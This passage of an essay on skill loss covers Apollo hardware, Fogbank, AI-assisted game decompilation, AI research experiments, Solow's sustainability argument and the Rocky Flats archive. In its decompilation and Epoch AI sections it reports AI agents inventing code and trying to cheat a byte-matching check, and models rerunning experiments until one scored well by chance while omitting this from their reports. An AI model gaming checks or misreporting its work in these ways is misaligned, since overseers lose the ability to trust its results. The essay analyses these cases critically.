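Deciding between these explanations would require evidence from the 1960s. If Apollo's engineers had measured permeability and set a minimum for it, and Orion's designers had never heard of this, then that knowledge was lost between the two programs. But Apollo's engineers had no such knowledge to pass on if they had never considered permeability.

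Either way, the change of method weakened the evidence that the shield was safe. Apollo's flights had tested Avcoat in a honeycomb, so the new shield's makers could not rely on Apollo's record for any property that the switch to blocks might have changed. NASA found the problem by first flying the new shield without a crew.

### What an old object can and cannot tell an engineer

Engineers can measure the parts of a surviving engine to fill gaps in its drawings. They can also test the parts to resolve questions about performance. Aerojet Rocketdyne knew that its printed injector was good because engineers could compare it with the old one, fired under the same conditions. Without the old injector, they would have had only the Apollo test records, which lacked some of the data they wanted.

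But an object is poor evidence of how people made it. A scan shows where a weld is, but not which weld came first or how the worker kept the metal from warping. It also does not show which details matter. If a bracket is a millimetre off from the drawing, a worker may have moved it to fix a problem or may have been careless.

Measuring several engines helps engineers tell deliberate changes from random errors. The Space Review counted five F-1s in storage at one NASA site. If errors were random, the same bracket would be off in the same direction on all five engines only one time in 16, so a match would suggest a deliberate change. But if engineers checked one measurement on each of an engine's 400 parts, about 25 would match by chance. They would still need to look at the size of the differences, or ask someone who had worked on the engines.

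A museum that wants to help future engineers should therefore keep more than one example and some unfinished parts. Engineers could learn things about the order of work from a half-welded chamber that they couldn't see in a finished one.

### When to design a replacement

Designing a replacement makes most sense when people need what the original does and can test the new version properly before depending on it. Engineers can run a rocket engine on the ground for as long as it would run in flight, so they can risk changing how they make it. Ground tests of a heat shield reproduce the heat but not a whole return from the Moon. NNSA could not run the decisive test of Fogbank, a nuclear detonation.

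Restoring the original is more attractive when the tools survive, some of the workers are available and the order is large. If the suppliers and tools have gone, restoration means rebuilding a small part of the old industry, perhaps for only a few dozen engines. Rocketdyne still had experienced workers in 1992, but it never received the order.

Redesigning can also give newcomers skills they will use again. For example, taking a good engine apart better prepares an engineer to judge a contractor's new one. Chris Crumbly, who managed advanced development for the Space Launch System, said in NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* that hands-on work with the F-1 helped make NASA's staff "smart buyers" of what industry offered.

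However, a replacement restores the capability but not the old skill. The printed injector works as well as the original, but its makers need a laser-melting machine and have not learned to make injectors the way Apollo's machinists did. This hardly matters to NASA, which wants thrust at a reasonable price, as long as it can get the machines. It would matter to anyone who wanted the skill as a backup in case the machines were lost.

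## Whether AI can store, teach and restore lost skills

Unlike an autopilot, which can fly an approach but cannot explain how, an AI system can often do a task, explain it, set exercises in it and help people reconstruct it from old records. This is the strongest objection to fears of skill loss. If an AI that anyone can consult still has the skill, it is not lost when the last human expert retires, much as a printed poem survives the last person who knew it by heart.

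The objection combines three claims: the AI can do the task, people can learn it from the AI, and people could still do it if the AI were gone. Either of the first two can be true without the next. A hospital's AI might read scans better than any doctor and explain every reading, even though no doctor there has learned to read scans from it. If the AI failed, nobody at the hospital could read that afternoon's scans. The doctors might learn to do so later, but only if the AI were restored or they had another teacher.

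### Recovering the source code of old games

The best evidence for the first claim comes from video games. Programmers write a game as source code, which people can read and change. A compiler then translates it into machine instructions, losing most of the names and comments that made the code intelligible. Reconstructing source code from the finished game is called decompilation. Hobbyists do this to run old games on new machines, to modify them or to recreate code that may be lost (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

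Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it much faster. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* lists GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo among the projects that had reached major milestones within a few weeks. Many of these projects built on five or six years of volunteer work, and AI largely finished the last part, where such projects used to stall.

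AI can also do this without volunteers' groundwork. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of problems built from private programs, whose source code a model is unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of the problems on the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four attempts. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent.

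### Why an automatic check makes restoration easier

A programmer's account of one such project shows how badly AI can do this work when nothing checks it. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months spent decompiling a popular shooting game. In the first month, three AI agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They worked through about 80 per cent of the game. The game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was extremely readable.

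The code was also wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed other parts as unnecessary. The reviewing agent approved many of these changes because it relied on the other agents' comments justifying them instead of comparing the code with the original. Visible progress had also misled Heumann's team into thinking the work was good. They concluded that they had never properly defined what counted as correct.

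They then added an automatic check that compared each reconstructed function (a small unit of a program) with the original, byte for byte. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, the agents at first tried to cheat the check. Eventually they rebuilt 99 per cent of the functions, and 83 per cent matched exactly. The functions that don't match may still work, because different instructions can have the same effect, but Heumann can be less sure of them.

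A check also makes it worthwhile to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this formula predicts that four attempts would solve 96 per cent of the SRE-Bench problems. The actual figure was 69 per cent, so many of its failures were on problems it could not solve however often it tried. Repeated attempts also help only if there is some way to recognise the successful one. Picking one of the four answers at random would do no better on average than making a single attempt.

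The same method should work on old business software, much of which is in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that few young programmers learn. TechSpot mentions banks' overnight processing jobs as a suitable case. A bank can run the old and new programs on the same transactions and compare the results. A single blog post about COBOL sent IBM's share price down sharply in 2026, evidently because investors expected AI to be good at this work, but the fall isn't evidence that any bank had succeeded at it.

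Reproducing what the old program does would not recover everything its programmers knew. Suppose the program treats accounts opened before 1987 differently. An AI can reproduce that rule exactly without any evidence of whether it came from a law, a contract or a mistake. The bank doesn't need to know the rule's origin until the law changes and somebody has to decide which rules to keep.

Physical skills are harder to restore because checking the result takes longer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program that checks mathematical proofs responds within seconds, while calculating whether a new material would be stable takes hours and gives only an indirect answer, and trying to make the material can take months. The decisive check for Fogbank was a nuclear explosion, which was not available. An AI could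 have suggested many ways to make Fogbank, but its makers would still have had to find out slowly which of them worked.

### Know-how that no one has written down

AI models learn mainly from what people have recorded, and much tacit knowledge is missing from those records. Bisht and colleagues give examples from research on solid battery materials. Laboratories learn which published recipes need an undocumented adjustment and which measurements are misleading because of the shape of the sample. Several groups may have tried a family of materials and given up on it without publishing the failure. Letting a model search the literature doesn't fill these gaps.

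AI could store some tacit knowledge if people kept better records. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which researchers trained a machine-learning model on unpublished records of failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. A factory whose experts are about to retire might therefore gain more from recording its failed batches than from interviewing the experts again about how to make a good one.

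The best documented success in capturing experienced workers' know-how is an AI assistant for customer-support agents. Brookings notes that it worked by learning the tacit knowledge of the firm's best agents and passing it on to newer ones. Support agents are unusually easy to learn from because they work in writing and the customer's reply shows whether the answer helped. A retiring welder leaves no such record unless somebody films the work and notes which welds later failed, and even the film would not capture what the welder felt through the torch.

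The Brookings commentary goes further and argues that AI would be largely useless in a newly invented programming language until people had written a lot of code in it. This is probably too pessimistic. A new language comes with a manual and a compiler, so an AI could write code and see at once whether it worked. The argument is more convincing for a craft in which mistakes take months to appear.

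### A method that two models could not rediscover

The research group Epoch AI tested something close to rebuilding knowledge from scratch. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the group asked two AI models to invent a better way to train an AI. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

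On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. After the researchers allowed for the extra time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's report mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

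Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reimplementing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. Fable 5 also did not match the method when given the text of the original paper. Similarly, Collins found that nobody in his study managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone.

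The experiment concerns only one method, and another might have been easier to rediscover. The result may also soon be out of date, because AI is improving so fast. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. But even the newest models can fall short on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and none met the standard it expects of employees.

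The misleading reports are a more serious problem than the low scores for a generation that has lost a skill. Epoch AI's researchers found the padding because they knew how to examine such experiments. People who needed the AI to restore a skill would be less able to tell a real success from an inflated one, unless they could check the results automatically.

### The hobbyists' site that closed

AI's success at decompilation has not been good for the people who used to do it. The website decomp.dev tracked the percentage of each game that volunteers had recreated, across dozens of projects. On 15 October 2026 its founder, Luke Street, announced that it was closing. Street agreed that AI could greatly speed up the work if people guided and reviewed it, but wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken", according to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has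 been broken*.

Some people had copied unfinished projects and completed them with AI against the wishes of those who started them. Others used the volunteers' code to rush out barely working versions of a game before the volunteers could release their own. Koebler reports that it had also become impossible to track which projects people were mainly doing themselves. The percentages had once motivated volunteers because each fraction of a point took real effort, but Street thought they had become a "hollow numbers game".

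Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* says that the site disabled its public index but will keep its records of existing projects, and volunteers can carry on elsewhere, so the closure does not show how many people have stopped. Still, McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether. The games have mostly benefited, since projects that had stalled for years are now being finished, though some of the new versions are poor.

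Decompilation is close to an ideal case for storing a skill in AI. AI is very good at it, and the original game survives, so anyone can check the result. A beginner could ask the AI to explain a function, try to recreate it alone and see immediately whether the attempt matches. But AI's ability to teach the skill is of little use if people no longer see a reason to learn it. Volunteers used to need one another because a project took years and a variety of skills. A small function would have been a natural first task for a newcomer, but an AI can now finish it in less time than the newcomer needs to read it.

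People also tend not to use AI as a teacher even when they could. The guiding tutor in the school trial avoided harm, but a university professor writes in the Brookings commentary that students usually ask for the solution rather than a hint, and would switch to a competitor if a commercial model refused to give it.

An organisation that plans to rely on an AI as its teacher should test the AI's teaching while it still has experts. It could have a few newcomers learn the task from the AI alone, then ask the experts to judge the work they do without it. The studies of Polish endoscopists and Bastani's students could not show whether an AI can teach a skill by itself, because the doctors already had the skill and the students also had ordinary lessons.

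### A proof that came before its readers

Mathematics offers the clearest example of having a result without understanding it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

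Mathematicians could be certain so quickly because they did not have to read the proof. They only had to confirm that the final statement, with its definitions, was the Riemann hypothesis, and the computer checked the rest. Reading all 17 million lines would take one person about 14 working years, at ten lines a minute for eight hours a day. Even Alpöge, who had guided the approach, said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

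The gap may close fairly quickly. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he had confirmed it with his own computer checks. At the same speed, this version would take about 16 days to read. Someone could read every line without seeing why the proof works, but reading it is a realistic place to start, and Claude can answer questions about the difficult steps.

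If every AI disappeared, mathematicians would still have the proof and could study it, but they might not be able to find another like it. A file can preserve a result for later generations, while the skill of producing such results would have to survive in people or in a working AI.

### How a shared store could fail

Many people now consult the same few AI models, so a failure could deprive them all of a skill at once. A model that people can download, copy and run on their own computers protects against some failures much better than others.

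A government can order a company to withdraw its model. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for everyone the same day to comply. The government dropped the restrictions about two and a half weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to address security risks and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

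Anthropic's other models kept working, so most users could have switched to one of them. Switching is enough if the weaker model also has the skill. Going back from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would have reduced the share of SRE-Bench problems solved at the first attempt from 88 to 56 per cent. A government can stop new downloads of a model but cannot easily remove the copies people already have. It can still ban their use, and a hospital would presumably comply.

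A less dramatic risk is that AI becomes too expensive. Heumann estimated that the work on the shooting game would cost about €1,200 with subscriptions and $200,000 or more without them, Tom's Hardware reports. If subscriptions disappeared, hobbyists could hardly afford such a project, and anyone who had given up the skill because AI was cheap would have little choice. People who have downloaded a model pay for computers and electricity instead. Several companies can also run the same model for customers, and competition between them should keep its price closer to the cost of running it. A very large job would still be expensive.

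When an online AI service fails, everyone who depends on it loses it at once. If a hundred hospitals use the same service to read scans, none of them can send its scans to a neighbour during an outage. If each hospital runs its own copy, a small hospital's computers may well break down more often, but the other 99 can usually help. Local copies do not protect against a fault in the model itself, since every copy has it. They also require people who can keep the computers running, which is another skill to maintain.

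Downloading a model helps least if the hardware to run it is lost, because a model is a very large file of numbers that is useless without suitable chips. Owners could keep spare machines, or a smaller model that runs slowly on ordinary computers, but the hardware would eventually wear out in either case. Making advanced chips depends on a great deal of tacit knowledge, and an AI is a poor place to keep the only copy of it, because people would need that knowledge most when they had no chips left to run the AI.

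## Deciding which skills the next generation should inherit

Few people today can thatch a roof, drive a team of oxen or use a slide rule, and hardly anyone minds. Like these, most lost skills disappeared because something cheaper or better replaced them. In *‘Deskilling’*, Rao quotes The Atlantic's advice to resist "the tug of sentimentality" about obsolete abilities. The advice is sound, because the effort one generation put into a skill is no reason for the next to repeat it.

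People who lose a skill may still suffer. When factories mechanised in the late nineteenth century, workers whose jobs depended on the old knowledge had fewer openings and usually lower pay, Matt Beane of the University of California told Communications of the ACM. But the harm fell on those workers, and most of their grandchildren had no use for the skill.

People rarely miss skills they never learned, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that losing a skill did no harm. The digital ethicist Charles Ess cites an extreme case, Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which citizens are content without freedom because nobody taught them to want it. A generation deciding what to teach therefore needs some test other than whether anyone will regret the loss.

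### What earlier warnings got right

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who was unimpressed by the invention of writing. The king expected that people who could look things up would stop exercising their memories, and would seem wise after much reading while understanding little. Socrates added that a written text cannot answer a reader's questions. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) opens with this passage as an early warning about technology and skill.

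The king correctly predicted that people would memorise less, and hardly any educated person today can recite an epic. But he overestimated the harm, because readers gained access to far more than anyone could memorise. His worry that readers would seem wise without being wise has held up better, as has Socrates' remark that a text can't answer questions. The scientists who failed to build a TEA laser from published papers needed someone they could telephone. AI largely overcomes this limitation of books, since it can answer questions about almost any text, but it makes seeming wise even easier.

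In the 1970s, many parents and teachers similarly feared that pocket calculators would stop children from learning arithmetic. Adults probably do less long division than their grandparents did, and few of them need it. But they need enough feel for numbers to notice a mistake. Someone who multiplies 48 by 21 and reads 10,080 on the display should suspect that they pressed a wrong key, because 50 times 20 is only 1,000. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, so the fear may have proved wrong partly because people acted on it.

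Other warnings were less well founded. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, recalls that some people in the 1920s thought the telephone would isolate its users and ruin their capacity to deal morally with one another.

Past false alarms about new tools are reassuring about AI only if AI resembles those tools. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that writing and numeracy often reorganised mental work without causing a decline. They think AI is different because it also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. This is a difference of degree, since readers can borrow opinions from books too. But a calculator leaves its user to decide which calculation to do and whether the answer makes sense, and people can hand both decisions to an AI.

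### Does the next generation need the same skills?

The economist Robert Solow argued in his 1991 lecture *Sustainability* that people should leave their successors "a generalised capacity to create well-being, not any particular thing." He began with a UNESCO text that asked every generation to leave water, air and soil as pure as it found them. Taken literally, this would forbid roads, dams and piers, and Solow doubted that he would be better off in a country exactly as the Iroquois had left it. In his view, a society may use up its aluminium if it leaves its successors another way to do the same jobs, perhaps with plastics.

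The argument covers skills as well as metals. In *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, Solow (1992) counted technological knowledge and the supply of skills among the things that determine how well later generations can live. A craft can therefore die out without wronging those generations or anyone else, as long as they receive something at least as useful in its place.

Solow illustrated that condition with North Sea oil. He said Britain had spent its proceeds on consumption and unemployment, while Norway had tried to invest much of its own. A hospital that stops teaching doctors to read scans unaided has a similar choice about the money it saves. The doctors' successors may gain if the hospital buys better scanners or teaches the doctors something more valuable, but if it spends everything on this year's running costs, they inherit neither the skill nor anything to replace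 it.

Defenders of "strong sustainability" reply that some assets have no substitute. Buying more boats can help a fleet when fish become scarce, but not once the fish are gone. Solow allowed for rare exceptions such as Yosemite, which he thought people should preserve for its own sake. He also admitted that his reasoning assumes people can replace one resource with another on reasonable terms, and that the cost rises as they replace more.

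Few individual skills are irreplaceable in this sense. A machine or a different method can usually do the job, and people can recover a lost skill, unlike an extinct species. The makers of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, relearned how to produce it within a decade of discovering that they needed to.

The better candidates are skills that people need to use everything else they inherit, in the way that fishing boats need fish. One is the ability to learn something difficult from records and experiments. It lets people recover many other skills, and manuals are useless without it. Another is the ability to judge whether a replacement is good enough, since Solow's scheme depends on somebody making that comparison. He would presumably have counted both as part of the general capacity we owe our successors, so he and his critics need not disagree here.

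People learn to experiment only by working on particular problems, just as Polanyi's medical student learned to recognise diseases by examining particular patients. A society that wants its young people to be good at learning hard things therefore has to keep some hard things for them to learn, but it can choose from many.

### Moral skill in soldiers

Solow valued skills for the living standards they make possible. The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that some are also worth having in themselves. Soldiers learn to use force with restraint by making decisions, seeing the results and hearing from more experienced people where they went wrong. If weapons select their own targets, soldiers lose this practice, and Vallor calls the result moral deskilling. She thinks it would be a serious loss even if the machines decided at least as well as people. She argues that we would be sorry if no human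 could still make beautiful and useful objects, even if machines could make them all. She thinks moral skill matters far more than craftsmanship.

Vallor also argues on practical grounds that a society that expects courage and compassion of its soldiers can tell them apart from mercenaries and welcome them home, and that former enemies find it easier to trust each other after the war. Giving a human supervisor the power to veto a weapon's decisions would not preserve these qualities. Some systems allow only a fraction of a second for the veto, and one person may have to supervise dozens or hundreds of machines. The supervisor would also lack the expertise to overrule a decision, because that expertise comes from making many such decisions, and by then nobody would be making them.

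The best reply is that people bring their moral skill to war from the rest of their lives. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues this using Vallor's own example of a virtuous soldier, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between advancing troops and fleeing Vietnamese villagers to stop the killing during the 1968 My Lai massacre. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and that he had been a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd adds that if people could learn to judge conduct in war only through war, civilians would have no basis for overseeing their own armed forces.

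Thompson's story shows that decency learned elsewhere can survive in battle, but not that it usually does. Many of the men who took part in the massacre had presumably gone to church too. It also takes less expertise to recognise a massacre than to judge within seconds whether an automated counter-attack on a computer network is proportionate. Hovd's reply therefore works well against the fear that automation will leave soldiers unable to tell right from wrong, but less well against the fear that they will be poor supervisors.

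Hovd also argues that soldiers can lose ethical know-how without harm if their army preserves it in its institutions and the design of its weapons. He retells a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre that suggests how hard it would be to preserve. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six walked towards Scharre's sniper team with some goats, to spot for Taliban fighters. She was a lawful target under the laws of war, but nobody on the team raised the idea of shooting her. Engineers who programmed a weapon with only those laws would have left out what every man there knew, that shooting her would be wrong. They could add a rule about children, but they would have to think of each such case in advance.

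Nobody has yet shown that automation causes moral deskilling. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, proposes to examine the theory through philosophical analysis and psychology experiments, because the technology is too new and too powerful for researchers to wait for a long-term study.

### Capacities that make up a good life

Avigail Ferdman concedes more to Solow than Vallor does. She accepts that losing skills such as basket-weaving or coding may be harmless, and that new technology has always freed people to learn other things. She worries about losing what she calls core human capacities, including the capacities to know, create, form relationships and exert one's will. She holds that a good life consists partly in exercising these well, so a person who lost them would be worse off even if machines met every need.

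Ferdman calls the problem structural because people seldom develop such capacities alone. A newcomer learns from a mentor how to do something and why it is worth doing well. Once most people stop valuing a capacity, newcomers have neither a teacher nor a motive to learn it, and advice to resist temptation will help only those with unusual willpower. The hobbyists who gave up decompiling games were in a similar position, since they still had the skill but saw less reason to use it.

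Ferdman applies the argument to AI assistants that plan people's lives. A user loses nothing important by letting an assistant arrange a meeting. A user who also lets it choose the day's priorities, settle quarrels with friends and propose a career gets much less practice at forming plans and more at following them. Ferdman worries most about automating writing, planning, searching and deciding at the same time, because people then have few other chances to practise.

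One reply is that people may find places to exercise these capacities anyway. Someone who no longer plans her working day may use the time to organise a choir, which takes a lot of planning. Ferdman agrees that handing over a task does no harm if people exercise the same capacities elsewhere. Her case therefore depends on how many people do, and her evidence on that is tentative.

A deeper objection is that people disagree about what makes a life good, and parents have no right to settle the matter for their grandchildren. Solow said much the same about what future people will want: "it is none of our business." This is a good reason not to force a fixed list of accomplishments on everyone, but a weaker reason to let general capacities lapse, because what people want depends partly on what they have learned. A woman who learned to reason carefully as a child can still let an AI do it for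 her, whereas one who never learned has less choice.

### Who saves and who pays

Someone who lets her own skill lapse gets the free time and bears the risk. But when a generation stops teaching a skill, it keeps the savings, and the risk falls on people who may not have been born yet and can't vote or bargain. Even young people who want the training often cannot pay for it, as Ide's model of novices and experts shows.

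Markets do little to correct this. Solow pointed out that at real interest rates of 5 or 6 per cent, a dollar a generation from now is worth about 25 cents today. Suppose a hospital stops training radiologists to read scans unaided. It saves money this year, and its older radiologists can still read scans unaided until they retire in perhaps 25 years. At those rates, each dollar of loss after that counts for about a quarter as much as a dollar saved now. In principle a government could act as trustee for the people who will bear the loss, but Solow observed that governments often seem to discount the future even more steeply than the bond market does.

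Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) write in *Brainrot* that companies that sell AI have no apparent economic incentive to address the problem either. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling, although the conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and much of the research on deskilling is published elsewhere, such as the colonoscopy studies in medical journals. The result is still good evidence that the people who build AI have paid little attention to the subject.

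Present generations do not always shortchange future ones. Solow suspected that earlier Americans had saved too much for descendants who were considerably richer than they were. He also noted that it is inconsistent to worry about the next century's poor while ignoring today's. A hospital that pays to preserve its staff's ability to work without automation has less to spend on current patients, so a duty to future generations can't require preserving every skill.

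### A rule for ordinary cases

For a skill that matters only for what it produces, the decision is like buying insurance. Let $U$ be the yearly cost of keeping the skill, $p$ the chance in any year that somebody will need it, and $L$ the extra loss if they then have to rebuild it. Keeping the skill is worthwhile when

$$U < p \times L$$

If the chance of needing a skill is 2 per cent a year and being without it would lose $500 million, it is worth paying up to $10 million a year to keep it. Over thirty years, the chance of needing the skill at least once is about 45 per cent.

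$L$ should include both the cost of rebuilding the skill and the damage done while people wait for it. It should exclude costs they would have paid even if they had kept the skill, such as materials. It should also exclude the savings from dropping the skill, which are already in $U$.

Usually nobody knows $p$, so it often helps to calculate how low it would have to be for dropping the skill to make sense. If upkeep costs $4 million a year and lacking the skill when it is needed would cost $500 million, the threshold is 0.8 per cent a year, or once in 125 years. People who cannot say whether the true chance is 2 or 5 per cent may still be confident that it is above 0.8 per cent.

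The rule also applies to partial measures. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full team costs $9 million a year and would prevent the whole $500 million loss, while two experts with a good archive cost $2 million a year and would reduce the loss to $150 million. If the loss has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, the full team saves an expected $10 million a year, for a net gain of $1 million. The smaller arrangement saves an expected $7 million, for a net gain of $5 million. Anyone who compared the full team only with having no team would keep the skill but spend too much on it.

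If the cost of keeping a skill, the chance of needing it and the loss from lacking it stay the same from year to year, the interest rate makes no difference, because the costs and expected benefits fall in the same years. It matters a great deal in cases like the hospital's, where the savings begin at once but the losses come decades later. When the choice is close, it is better to keep the skill for now, because the next generation can drop it at any time but may need years to recover it once it is lost.

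### Was forgetting Fogbank the cheaper course?

Fogbank is one of the few cases with published costs, and it is not clear that preserving the knowledge would have cost less than relearning it. GAO reported a $69 million overrun, of which $24 million went to keeping the Pantex assembly plant on standby in fiscal year 2008. At that rate, standby for the roughly fifteen years between the old and new Fogbank plants would have cost about $360 million, more than five times the overrun.

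However, Pantex is larger than the plant that made Fogbank, and a small Fogbank crew would probably have cost much less to keep. Spread over fifteen years, the $69 million comes to $4.6 million a year. Keeping the skill would have been cheaper if a crew could have stayed in practice for less than that, perhaps by making small batches in the surviving pilot plant. There is no public figure for the cost of such a crew.

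The $69 million also excludes some of the costs of forgetting, such as the relearning the government had planned for and the Navy's extra work during the delay. It excludes the new plant as well, though the government might eventually have had to replace the old buildings regardless.

The comparison also relies on hindsight. If the officials who stopped production had seen an even chance that Fogbank would be needed again, they should have been willing to pay only half as much to keep it, or $2.3 million a year. But they also could not know that rebuilding would succeed. A one-in-ten chance of a failure costing $1 billion (an invented figure) would have added $100 million to the expected loss. If Fogbank were certain to be needed, keeping it would then have been worth about $11 million a year instead of $4.6 million. The case for keeping Fogbank therefore depends less on the overrun than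 on how likely it seemed that rebuilding would fail.

### Where the rule fails

Some losses have no agreed price. An accountant can estimate the cost of a delayed warhead, but not what a country loses when its soldiers no longer know how to show restraint. People can still use the rule to see what they are assuming. If keeping a skill costs $12 million a year and its practical benefits justify spending only $10 million, citizens can argue about whether its other value is worth $2 million a year, which is easier to discuss sensibly than whether the skill is priceless.

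The rule also goes wrong when people apply it to one skill at a time, even though the skills may all fail together. Suppose each of ten skills has a 2 per cent chance of being needed in any year, and lacking it then would cost $500 million. If the needs are unrelated, two or more arise in the same year only about 1.6 per cent of the time. Experts from other fields can then help with whichever skill is missing, and $100 million a year is a reasonable limit on spending to keep all ten.

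If all ten depend on the same AI service, one failure creates all ten needs at once. The separate losses still add up to $5 billion, but the true loss may be much larger, because ten groups would compete for the same few capable people and some would have to wait for others to finish. If the loss came to $15 billion, keeping all ten skills would be worth $300 million a year, three times the total from the separate calculations. Ten managers could each follow the rule correctly and still leave society badly underinsured. Solow's advice to insure against potentially catastrophic errors fits this case better than ten separate calculations, though someone still has to decide which failures are likely enough to insure against.

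The skills people need to check the machine are the hardest to value. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year reading scans, and doctors catch 600 of them. A hospital manager who counts only the days when the AI is down will overlook those 600 catches and conclude that the hospital rarely needs the doctors' skill. If the doctors lose the skill, the records will show fewer errors because nobody will be reporting them. Gutoreva and colleagues cite research showing that people who rely too heavily on automated advice become worse at detecting its mistakes. An estimate of $p$ made after the skill has declined may therefore be far too low, and the people who could have corrected it will be gone.

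Vallor's requirement that a supervisor must have practised the decisions she supervises is too strict for some work. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. Mathematicians could accept a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to find it themselves. In such work, people can let the original skill go and keep only the skill of checking. But often the only way to check an AI's reading of a scan in time to help the patient is for a person to read the scan too. A hospital in that position needs people who can read scans for as long as it uses the AI, and the cost of training them is part of the cost of the AI.

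## Keeping skills in use and testing work without the machine

An organisation that wants to keep a skill can, in rough order of cost, store records of it, schedule practice for the people who have it, reserve posts in which newcomers learn it, or go on producing at a low rate. Each method guards against loss at different stages, so an organisation that pays for only one can still lose the skill.

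### Records: the Rocky Flats archive

Records matter when the experts have gone and their successors have only the documents. They take little effort to keep because a box in a vault needs no attention for decades, but that also makes the box easy to forget.

From 1952 the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, in American nuclear weapons. Federal agents raided it in June 1989 over alleged environmental violations, and production never resumed. *Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes how the plant's reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures went into a vault in Denver. Around 2000 a project manager from Los Alamos National Laboratory scanned some of the technical reports, but the effort to move the whole archive resumed only in 2019. In August 2020 a team took 519 boxes to Los Alamos, according to the Office of Environmental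 Management's *EM, Los Alamos National Laboratory Preserve America's Nuclear Knowledge Base* (2020). Three decades after the plant closed, Los Alamos could quickly retrieve only about a quarter of the technical reports electronically.

The archive has already saved money. Los Alamos was planning $2.5 million of experiments when former Rocky Flats employees remembered that the plant had done them years before. Staff found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes, but they searched only because somebody remembered the work. Los Alamos is building an index, and a good one would help a younger engineer who thought to look.

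The dates suggest that people did more than documents to restore pit production. Los Alamos regained the ability to make pits for the stockpile in 2007, thirteen years before the 519 boxes arrived. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Actinide Research Quarterly* (2012), Robert Putnam, who had directed the programme, gives much of the credit to retired Rocky Flats workers. Many came to Los Alamos for months or years at a time. The first group advised on equipment and plant layout, and a second advised on maintenance and the sealed gloveboxes used to handle plutonium. The early scans may have helped too, but Putnam's account is mostly about the advisers.

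Such advisers will not always be available. *Knowledge transfer* (Bartman, 2021) profiled five former Rocky Flats employees who went on to work at Los Alamos. One of them, David Olivas, joined the plant in 1978, retired from Los Alamos in 2006, and then returned as a contractor to teach the next generation. An archive is best indexed while people like Olivas can still explain its contents, but a plant that has just closed is unlikely to have money for that.

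Stored records can also go missing. CBS News' *U.S. Can't Find Files On Investigation Into Rocky Flats Nuclear Weapons Plant* reported that the US Justice Department lost track of more than 60 boxes of legal files from its criminal investigation of Rocky Flats. Production records are just as easy to lose. Film can show movements that a written procedure leaves out, but people can lose or forget it too.

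### Scheduled practice: flying by hand

Regular practice can stop experts from losing the skills for a task that a machine now performs. It costs more than keeping records because it takes up working time. It fails if people skip it or practise only the parts they already do well.

Airline pilots get little practice at manual flying in their ordinary work. At three large airlines, manual flying averaged less than five minutes of total flight time, according to *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from RASG-PA, the aviation safety group for the Americas.

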